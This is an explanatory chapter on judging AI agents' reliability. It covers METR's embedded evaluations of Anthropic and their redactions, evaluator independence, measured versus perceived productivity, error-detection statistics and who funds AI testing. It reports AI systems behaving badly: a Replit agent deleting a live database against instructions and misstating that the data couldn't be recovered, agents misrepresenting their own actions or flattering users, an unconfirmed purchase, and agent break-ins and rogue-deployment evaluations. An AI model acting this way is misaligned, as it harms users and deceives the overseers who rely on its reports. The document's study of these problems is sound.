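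Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and asks them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic hopes this will let evaluators understand its systems as well as it does.

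It also says evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Its evaluators include METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture helps businesses use AI, so it stands to gain if they trust AI more. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

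Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic would be unable to silence the evaluators because it had no veto over their conclusions. EconoTimes emphasized that Anthropic could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Both were right, and within three weeks readers could see how much the power to require redactions mattered.

The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was written under older terms. On October 20, the three METR researchers disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. After its comments, the researchers reworded some passages and improved a method, but changed none of their conclusions. They call the review relatively lightweight because they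 worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

OpenAI also promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On November 16 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

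### A factor of nearly two

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI progress, intended as an early warning. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* discussed whether its models had crossed that threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public read with what METR read.

The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

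Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its best guess, but "less than two" is equally true of 1.1 and 1.97. Someone familiar with Grossman's box of apples might have guessed that the figure was close to two, because a company that had measured 1.3 and wanted to sound reassuring could have said "less than one and a half". Most readers don't think this way, and they couldn't have known how unsure Anthropic was.

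METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on November 5, 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but the two disagreed about whether those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, which METR thought was plausible.

On the same day, METR published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024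 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

The public part of the case relies on an index that combines scores from many tests. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older results might have been understated, or that its models might be less closely tuned to these tests than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that tasks with clear answers may not represent messier work.

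METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but that METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details might help rival developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing the confidential information.

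On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Its policy counts either an observed or an expected speed-up, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It accepted that the warning applied but did not adopt METR's view that the July models might already have triggered it. The announcement came five days after METR's reports, but the timing alone can't show that METR caused it.

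### More access, less to show

The table compares the terms of four of these engagements.

| METR's work | What METR saw | What the companies could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: Anthropic's sabotage report | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers, one employee interview | Review METR's text before publication | METR agreed that the risk was low; Anthropic changed nothing |
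| February to March 2026: four companies | Best internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information | Leave silently or redact their own information, but not veto the final report | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones |
| October 2026: misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | Anthropic's internal report only | Veto or redact the review | No redactions; METR kept its conclusions |
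| November 2026: speed of research at Anthropic | Internal data, about 15 interviews, private version of the August report | Redact any non-public information, though METR could say whether this mattered | Progress about twice as fast; Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

Access is hard to combine with independence partly because the developer controls who gets in, and partly because evaluators have to keep more secret the more they learn. The review that Anthropic could have vetoed came out without redactions, but METR had seen little for it beyond one document. For the November assessment, METR had seen much more but could publish only a fraction of its best evidence.

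A company can leave an evaluator completely free to draw its own conclusions and still keep most of the evidence from the public. The value of this arrangement depends on how far readers can trust the evaluator's judgment.

### Friends, tokens and donors

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers "No" and gives several reasons for not trusting METR to check Anthropic.

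Gyges considers METR's personal ties to AI companies the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. METR is also much smaller than Anthropic, which has thousands of employees. METR told journalists that it had about 35.

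Gyges also objects to how METR is supported. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges estimates is worth millions of dollars. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded the organization that METR split off from. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had financed. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

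Finally, METR's staff know that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

METR's published policy addresses some of this. METR says its highest priority is for its assessments to be accurate and impartial, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. It is funded mainly by donations and refuses any that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. That rule doesn't address Gyges's complaint about investors. METR also confirms that it uses a significant number of free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Even if it accepted no more money from anyone connected to Anthropic, it would still need the company's models to do its work.

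Whether Gyges's argument about staffing holds depends on what METR is supposed to do. Two and a half people are too few to watch everything in a company of thousands, but they can study one question for eleven weeks. Similarly, a tester can learn a good deal about an invoice agent without working in the developer's accounts department.

The personal ties are harder to assess. In the E-Settle experiments, a few minutes of friendly conversation with a client did not significantly increase advisers' bias, but that is a poor guide to friendships that have lasted for years. METR's published work provides some direct evidence that it does not always protect its friends. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, before Gyges wrote, and in November it publicly challenged the company's August report.

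Both disagreements were fairly safe, however, since METR accepted each time that the risk of catastrophe was low. In November it was also partly repeating Anthropic. According to Brinsa, Amodei had said in September that AI's growing role in building AI was his first concern, and a company about to sell shares may not mind hearing that it is progressing twice as fast. METR has not yet published a conclusion that would force Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model, so nobody knows how it would act under such pressure.

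Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything. METR has said that it never meant to claim it was auditing companies or providing meaningful oversight, and Amodei, not METR, made the comparison with bank supervisors. But METR's attestations can be useful to readers even if it has no power over the company.

### Showing instead of vouching

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" companies' safety claims. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants readers to depend less on METR's word, and would like outside investigators to work as scientists do, by testing many ideas about the risk and publishing as much of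 the evidence as possible.

Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they could look at the evidence and judge difficult questions for themselves. In Hardwig's terms, she wants to shorten the chain of people relying on one another.

Cotra expects several benefits. Companies could learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from rapid progress than company employees do, could help set standards. The public could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it did a good job, and a developer can get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

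Her example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its code or prompts. She thinks a careful reader's interpretation of the incident is about as good as her own.

Her proposal would expose METR to more criticism, so she has less reason to exaggerate its merits than someone asking people to trust evaluators. But the first benefit she claims conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, since evidence that helps competitors copy a safety method may also help them build stronger models. Sometimes a company can share one kind of information without the other. For example, how it searches transcripts for break-ins seems safer to publish than how it trains its models. But in November METR was asking how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and much of the evidence on that must be what a competitor would most like to see.

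Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR published a report with redactions that kept readers from examining the best evidence for its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra as saying that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed its threshold, based on her reading of the report and the company's policy. Mowshowitz regrets the redactions but thinks the report was still worth having, and supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full version. A subpoena would let people Anthropic had not chosen examine the evidence without giving it to competitors.

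### What a reader can infer from hidden evidence

A reader who would not have understood the missing evidence loses less than it may seem. If METR would have reached and reported a different conclusion had the evidence been different, its conclusion is informative even if no one else can see why METR reached it. The reader is like Hardwig's patient, who has reason to believe the doctor without having the evidence behind the doctor's opinion.

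The best sign that METR would have said so is that it contradicted its host in print. METR's finding was also not what its own people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People examine unwelcome or surprising evidence more critically, so a conclusion that survives that scrutiny deserves somewhat more confidence than one its authors had hoped for.

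METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. This evidence isn't necessarily stronger than what METR could publish, though Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it is. A reader should therefore adopt METR's range of 1.3 to three along with its estimate of two.

Hidden evidence also makes later agreement almost worthless as confirmation. Within days of METR's report, many commentators had repeated that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast. Those who had seen only the published part could not have noticed a mistake in the unpublished evidence, so on that point they are like Goldman's disciple, who repeats whatever the master says. Another evaluator with its own access could add independent evidence, especially if it chose which records to read and whom to interview.

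Errors are also likely to last longer. METR published its criticism of the staff survey, so anyone can look for the same flaw in Anthropic's next survey, but outsiders can't make that kind of check when Anthropic has removed the analysis.

Suppose a tester tells the wholesaler that it has seen the developer's records of 10,000 foreign-currency invoices and considers the agent reliable, but that the developer has redacted the figures. The wholesaler should ask who picked the records, whether the tester could have published a finding that the agent was unreliable, and whether the tester could have disclosed that a redaction affected its findings. If the developer picked the records and could have blocked a bad report, the tester's statement may be worth little more than the developer's own.

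The wholesaler should also ask why the figures are secret. Anthropic has a plausible reason to hide how it trains its models, because a competitor could use the information, but a count of the invoices an agent entered wrongly would hardly help anyone build a better agent. A developer that removes such a count is probably more worried that customers will see it than that rivals will, so the wholesaler can treat the gap like any other missing result from a test it knows took place.

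## What operators and users report, compared with what was measured

An operator can count how many invoices its agent got wrong without asking the developer, because it has the bills, the entries and the bank statements. It also sees the agent do real work for months, which no developer or tester does. But few operators count errors, and much of what they and their staff say about an agent is an impression. Researchers have compared such impressions with measurements several times.

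### Programmers who thought they were faster

The best-known comparison is METR's July 2025 study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR paid $150 an hour to 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average.

The programmers listed jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix. They completed 246, which took about two hours each. Before starting a job, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

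The table shows the results for a job that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Programmers' own forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the measured figure could plausibly be anywhere from 102 to 139 minutes, but even 102 is well above the 80 minutes the programmers believed. They were free to stop using AI whenever it didn't help, but Becker and colleagues think the programmers' optimism may have led them to overuse it. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing instructions, waiting and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions.

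The measured times came from the programmers' own records of each job, so the same people supplied the evidence of a slowdown and believed there had been a speed-up. They predicted fairly well which jobs would take longest, but they misjudged whether AI made them faster. That depends on how long a job would have taken without AI, which nobody observes. The wholesaler should therefore give more weight to an operator's list of wrong entries than to the operator's opinion that the agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did.

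The slowdown finding is now out of date because the models are several generations old. It also came from expert programmers working on code they knew extremely well, where an assistant had little to add. People sometimes underrate AI, too. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which programmers finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster but guessed that they had gained about 35%. A buyer therefore can't correct users' estimates by subtracting a fixed amount.

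### A follow-up that lost its best cases

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called the results an unreliable signal. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect.

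The true gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of participants had held back jobs they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided any job that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the jobs that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one job took.

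Some of this may have affected the first study too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting jobs for the same reason, which could have made AI look less useful than it was. Holding jobs back is a less convincing explanation for why the programmers misjudged the jobs they did submit, unless they were thinking of their other work when they answered.

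Operators' records can have the same gap. If a firm sends its agent the clean, typed invoices and gives the faded scans to a clerk, the agent's error rate doesn't measure how well it handles faded scans. The wholesaler should ask which invoices the agent never received.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants spent eight hours trying to make the same program run faster, using either an older or a newer Claude model assigned at random. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This design can't measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI, but a wholesaler choosing between two agents doesn't need to know that. It could divide a month's invoices between them at random and compare the errors.

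### Impressions beside the records

In Hawaii, 79 doctors and other clinicians tried software that listens to appointments and drafts the medical notes, a simpler product than an agent. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) compared what the clinicians said with what the records system logged. Before the trial, 25 of them reported spending at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours. Afterwards, six reported this. According to the logs, frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes, but their time on records outside working hours fell by only 3.6 minutes a day, a drop that could have been due to chance.

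The comparison is rough because the survey covered everyone, while the logs covered only the 45 most frequent users. The clinicians also found the work much less demanding, and may have reported that relief as time saved.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers in early 2026. The typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier study, gave the lowest estimates of value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

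METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers instead, since they may have a more grounded view. A survey by the software company Atlassian, described in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), offers some support for this. Engineering leaders reported spending more time correcting AI output than developers did. In the same survey, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. AI improved a great deal in that time, so the drop probably came more from changes in the respondents or their expectations than from worse tools.

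A user can also be right about the time an agent saves them and unaware of the extra work it makes for somebody else. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analyzed records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' output, because colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back. An invoice clerk could likewise praise an agent whose mistakes the accountant has to deal with at the end of the month.

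Measurements sometimes agree with what users report. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft and estimated that those who adopted coding agents completed about 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the programmers surveyed said AI tools had made them more productive, and logs showed AI users typing more each month. But counting changes or characters doesn't measure the quality of the code. Similarly, an operator's log of 10,000 completed invoices shows only that the agent finished them, not whether it processed them correctly.

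### Errors that pass inspection

Most organisations rely on people to check whether an agent's work was right. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a survey of 306 practitioners in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation of their agents. The usefulness of that evaluation depends on how many errors people catch.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six small tasks with a coding agent, and in two of them the researchers had arranged for the agent to make a mistake that the automatic checks didn't catch. The participants knew that those checks covered only the basics. They still left the mistake in place in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the result four or five out of five.

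Participants were nearly as confident when the mistake remained as when they had fixed it. Time spent on the task was a much better sign of whether they had fixed it. Those who did had spent nearly 11 minutes, and the rest less than six. Frequent users of agents did no better than others, though skilled programmers did better than beginners. Three-quarters of participants fixed the mistake in a billing task, while only 8% fixed the hardest one. These were short exercises with no money at stake. A clerk who will have to explain a wrong payment might look harder, but will also have hundreds of other invoices to get through.

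A better display may not make people more accurate at checking an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's list of steps missed small but important errors. A new display that spelled out the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

Even when people notice failures, they forget many of them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific failure. The researchers then showed them examples from a list of 23 types, and every type was familiar to at least one user. How often users had recalled a type before seeing the examples was unrelated to how many had experienced it. For instance, 13 of 16 had used an agent that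 flattered them excessively, but nobody had mentioned it.

Participants also rated the most serious types of failure as the hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 participants rated each type, and reading an example may have made some of them too ready to say it had happened to them. Even so, the wholesaler will probably learn more by asking an operator "Has it ever paid a bill twice?" than by asking whether there have been any problems.

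### What ten errors can mean

The invoice operator's ten known errors in 10,000 jobs mean an error rate of 0.1% only if somebody would have noticed every error.

Suppose the ten errors came from a clerk who checked 200 randomly chosen jobs, and nobody looked at the other 9,800. The estimated error rate is then 10 / 200, or 5%, which is fifty times the 0.1% implied by ten errors in 10,000 jobs. The agent has probably made about 500 errors, of which about 490 remain undetected. Because of sampling error, the true rate may be anywhere from about 2.4% to 9%. The operator's evidence would then put the agent's error rate between the developer's 2% and the tester's 10%.

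If the ten errors came from complaints instead, there is no sample to calculate from. The wholesaler would have to estimate how often anyone notices an error:

errors made ≈ errors known / chance of noticing an error

| Share of errors that someone notices | Estimated errors in 10,000 jobs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 0.1% |
| 39%, the share that participants fixed in *Looks Fine to Me* | 25 | 0.25% |
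| 10% | 100 | 1% |
| 2% | 500 | 5% |

This share varies by type of error. A supplier that doesn't get paid will call, while one that gets paid twice may say nothing. An operator that relies on complaints can therefore give very reliable reports of missed payments but unreliable reports of double payments.

If the clerk checks 200 random jobs and finds no errors, the agent could still be making some. If its error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random jobs are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 200 jobs the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%. Any higher error rate would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time. The agent could plausibly have made up to 150 errors in the 10,000 jobs.

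To support a claim of 99.9% in this way, the operator would need about 3,000 clean checks. Only checked jobs count towards *n*, so an operator that has run 10,000 jobs and checked none can't use the rule. If the clerk catches only half the errors in the jobs she checks, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

### Praise, partnerships and silence

Operators have reasons not to do these calculations. The manager who bought the agent would rather not find 490 more errors, and a firm that has publicly announced its success has even more to lose. In February 2024, the payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that Klarna publicly backed away from this claim fifteen months later. The assistant ran on OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI promoted Klarna's figures as a customer success story, so the claim advertised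 both companies.

The same review cites a vendor-funded survey of more than 200 technology leaders. In it, 92% were confident that AI-written code was ready for use in live products, while 81% reported more problems in live products linked to such code. The leaders could have answered both questions honestly if they thought the gain was worth the problems. But a buyer who saw only the first figure would not learn about the problems.

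Developers also choose which customers to quote. Suppose an agent is bad, but one customer in ten is delighted with it anyway, perhaps because that customer has easy invoices or hasn't noticed the errors. A developer with 50 customers has a 99.5% chance of having at least one delighted customer to quote in its brochure. It would almost certainly have one for a good agent too, so the quotation has a likelihood ratio of about one, however sincere the customer is. The wholesaler would do better to ask for the full customer list and call five customers it picks itself.

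Some operators also sell agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied engineers at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the seller of one of the two tools in the study. The 24% is more credible than a testimonial because the researchers relied on logs and say that a completed code change isn't the same as value, but it is still a company's own estimate of how much a product like its own helps.

Fear of liability, by contrast, discourages operators from reporting failures. An operator whose agent sends one customer's records to another may face claims for damages, an investigation and lost business, so it may prefer to settle quietly. In Mittal and colleagues' study, only one of 14 people had experienced an agent exposing private information. Such leaks may be rare, but they are also easy to miss. If an operator noticed half of its leaks and disclosed a fifth of those, nine in ten would never become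 public, so the absence of reports would give a buyer little reassurance.

### Who reported the deleted database

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The first public account came from the user, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses and had been posting about his experiences with the agent on social media. Replit's chief executive then apologized and announced new safeguards, such as keeping test databases separate from live ones.

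Lemkin and Replit agreed about the deletion. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he later found that he could. About a tenth of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues found in Reddit posts were cases of agents misrepresenting their own actions. An operator investigating an incident should therefore rely on database or bank records before the agent's explanation.

Rabanser and colleagues mention two similar cases. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, bought something without asking for the required confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Journalists made both cases public. The one who reported the purchase was using the agent himself, while the one who exposed the chatbot had no part in running it. The city operated the chatbot but wasn't the first to tell the public about the problem.

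Developers and operators sometimes report failures first. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed break-ins by their own agents. Cases that become famous tend to involve people who have an audience, whereas an accountant who finds a deleted ledger is more likely to call the supplier's helpdesk than to publicize the failure. Famous cases also come without a count of the jobs that went well, so Lemkin's report is strong evidence that the agent could delete a live database in mid-2025, but almost no evidence of how often it did.

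### Making operators better witnesses

The easiest improvement is to check a random sample of jobs every month, including ones nobody has complained about. The clerk should enter each sampled invoice from the original without seeing the agent's entry, then compare the two. In the Hawaiian trial, clinicians rated 494 of more than 25,600 notes and called 87% of the 494 accurate. But they were judging notes they had used and submitted themselves, so their ratings are weaker evidence than a second person's check.

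Comparing two clerks' lists of errors can also show roughly how many errors both of them missed. Suppose they separately check the same 200 jobs. One finds eight errors, the other finds six, and four errors are on both lists. The second clerk found half of the first one's errors, which suggests that she finds about half of all errors. Since she found six, there are probably about 12 in total. Together the clerks found ten, so they probably both missed about two. This estimate will be too low if some errors are so hard to find that both clerks tend to miss them.

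Alternatively, the operator can plant errors and count how many its staff catch. If they catch 15 of 50 planted double bills, they probably catch about 30% of real ones, provided the two look alike. Planted errors might also keep staff alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but vigilance seems to fade quickly.

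Operators who report a reliability figure should also report how much of the work people did. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 68% of the practitioners it surveyed let their agents take at most about ten steps before a person stepped in. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes testing an agent and its human reviewers together on the firm's own cases, excluding any used to set up the system. People had to review 39.2% of one agent's cases and 29.6% of another's to reach the same reliability target of 76%.

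Operators could share their logs with a tester or with each other, after removing suppliers' names and account numbers. The wholesaler could then look for invoices like its own and count the errors in those.

Serious failures are too rare for one firm to find in its own sample, so operators would need to pool their reports. They could follow the model of US aviation, where NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and others, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if people report them promptly. A similar scheme for AI agents would reduce the fear of liability, though it might also spare operators who had been careless. Each report should include the agent's version, its instructions, how someone discovered the failure, how many similar jobs the agent had done, and how many of those the operator had checked. Without those numbers, an operator that checks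 3,000 jobs and reports 30 errors would look worse than one that checks nothing and reports none.

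## Who funds and appoints AI testers, and what the new rules require

Tests that many buyers can use cost more than paying a clerk to check one firm's invoices, and somebody has to choose who runs them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary survey from 2026, listed every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for the most advanced models and traced each one to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal.

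That leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per card. The same testers recur in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small group of donors, companies and governments provides the funding. It is significantly more concentrated than it would be by chance, but this is a weak test because few donors care about AI testing. It is more useful for a buyer to know that two testers may depend on the same funder.

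For example, Epoch AI, which built the FrontierMath test, received at least $34.6 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. That includes $22.7 million for general support in October 2026. METR has indirect ties to the same donor. These ties don't show that Epoch or METR slants its findings, and outsiders can ask whether funding affects the findings only because Epoch publishes its list of funders. Sharing a donor is probably less serious than sharing a task set, which can give both testers the same flawed task, such as an invoice that is too easy.

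The survey covers only what developers cite and what testers and funders disclose, so it misses any test a developer left out of its card. It also counts a quick run of a standard test the same as months of work. The 68% figure doesn't measure bias, because an internal test may be sound.

Another survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 outside sources, on subjects such as privacy, fairness and labor. It found that the developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial. A system card is therefore a poor guide to subjects its developer had little interest in measuring.

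### Writing the questions without running the test

A tester may have money and still not control its test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 test of AI agents by an international network of government institutes. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and labeled data in Kiswahili, and helped analyze the cybersecurity results. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the test, and the published record doesn't show that Kenya ran any of the models. The test report lists Kenyan staff among its authors, but that doesn't establish that Kenya could have repeated the test on its own.

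Adan and colleagues ask who decides what to test, and who controls the computers, data, money and model access needed for the test. They also ask on what terms the tester gets these resources and whether they are adequate. An independent tester can choose its subject, run the test, publish the results and continue its work without anyone else's approval.

The researchers applied these questions to 12 African evaluation projects and to the roles of ten institutes in three joint exercises. Testers that designed an evaluation but relied on others for the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the researchers worked from documents, so they may have missed work by the institutes that nobody recorded.

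The framework treats a grant as under the tester's control while it lasts, because the donor can't withdraw it at will, and treats free credits from a company as only partly under the tester's control. By that standard, METR's free use of developers' models threatens its independence more than its donations do. But grants end, and a tester that needs a renewal next year has some reason to please the donor. The framework accounts for this with a separate criterion for whether a tester can continue its work over time.

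The wholesaler could face the same problem. If a tester writes 200 good invoices but has the developer run them, the tester can't tell whether the developer quietly retried the failures.

### How different testers depend on others

Red-teamers under contract with a developer usually see more than other outsiders do. But Brundage and colleagues say that each contract is different, that the terms are rarely public, and that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A developer may also decide that it doesn't need outside testers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety policy only 25% for letting third parties replicate its evaluations. The policy promised outside tests if OpenAI thought a release needed deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI has since signed agreements with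 four outside assessors.

A commercial tester can have many customers, so losing one matters less. But it has a conflict of interest when it ranks the companies it sells to, as Gray Swan does. Kalkar and colleagues would borrow a rule from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The act bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Under a similar rule, an AI tester could not evaluate a developer and also sell it advice or repairs. Gray Swan, which offers both testing and safety training, would have to choose which to sell to each developer.

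Testers funded by donations don't have to win business from developers, but they need to keep their donors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic money unpredictable and insufficient for large-scale testing. Some donors may also have strong views about which risks matter, which would influence the questions testers ask.

Government institutes don't need repeat business either. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that political changes, funding restrictions and limits on salaries can hurt government bodies. A government may also want its own country's AI companies to do well. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* proposes nine criteria for deciding whether a government, its contractors, grant-funded outsiders or the AI companies should develop a particular evaluation. Deciding case by case makes sense, because testing whether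 an AI helps with biological weapons may require secret information and government staff, while testing invoice processing requires a good bookkeeper.

Uninvited researchers can ask whatever they like and publish what they find because no contract restricts them, but they also lack the protection a contract could give.

### Protecting researchers nobody invited

To find a fault, a researcher often has to make an agent misbehave, for example by tricking it into paying a supplier that doesn't exist. This may break the developer's terms of use. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Some will decide not to look for faults, so buyers can infer less about an agent's reliability from researchers' silence, just as they can infer less from employees' silence when employees fear losing their jobs.

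Adan and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for a safe harbor, a promise not to punish people for their research if they follow certain rules. Brundage and colleagues also want governments and developers to protect good-faith research and auditing, but only when it follows established best practices. They want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for harm.

Some such condition is necessary, or a thief could claim to be a researcher. But whoever writes the best practices will have a lot of power. If developers could require researchers to get approval before publishing, the safe harbor would turn uninvited testers into invited ones. The promise has to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, since a developer can stop most research on its product by closing the researcher's account.

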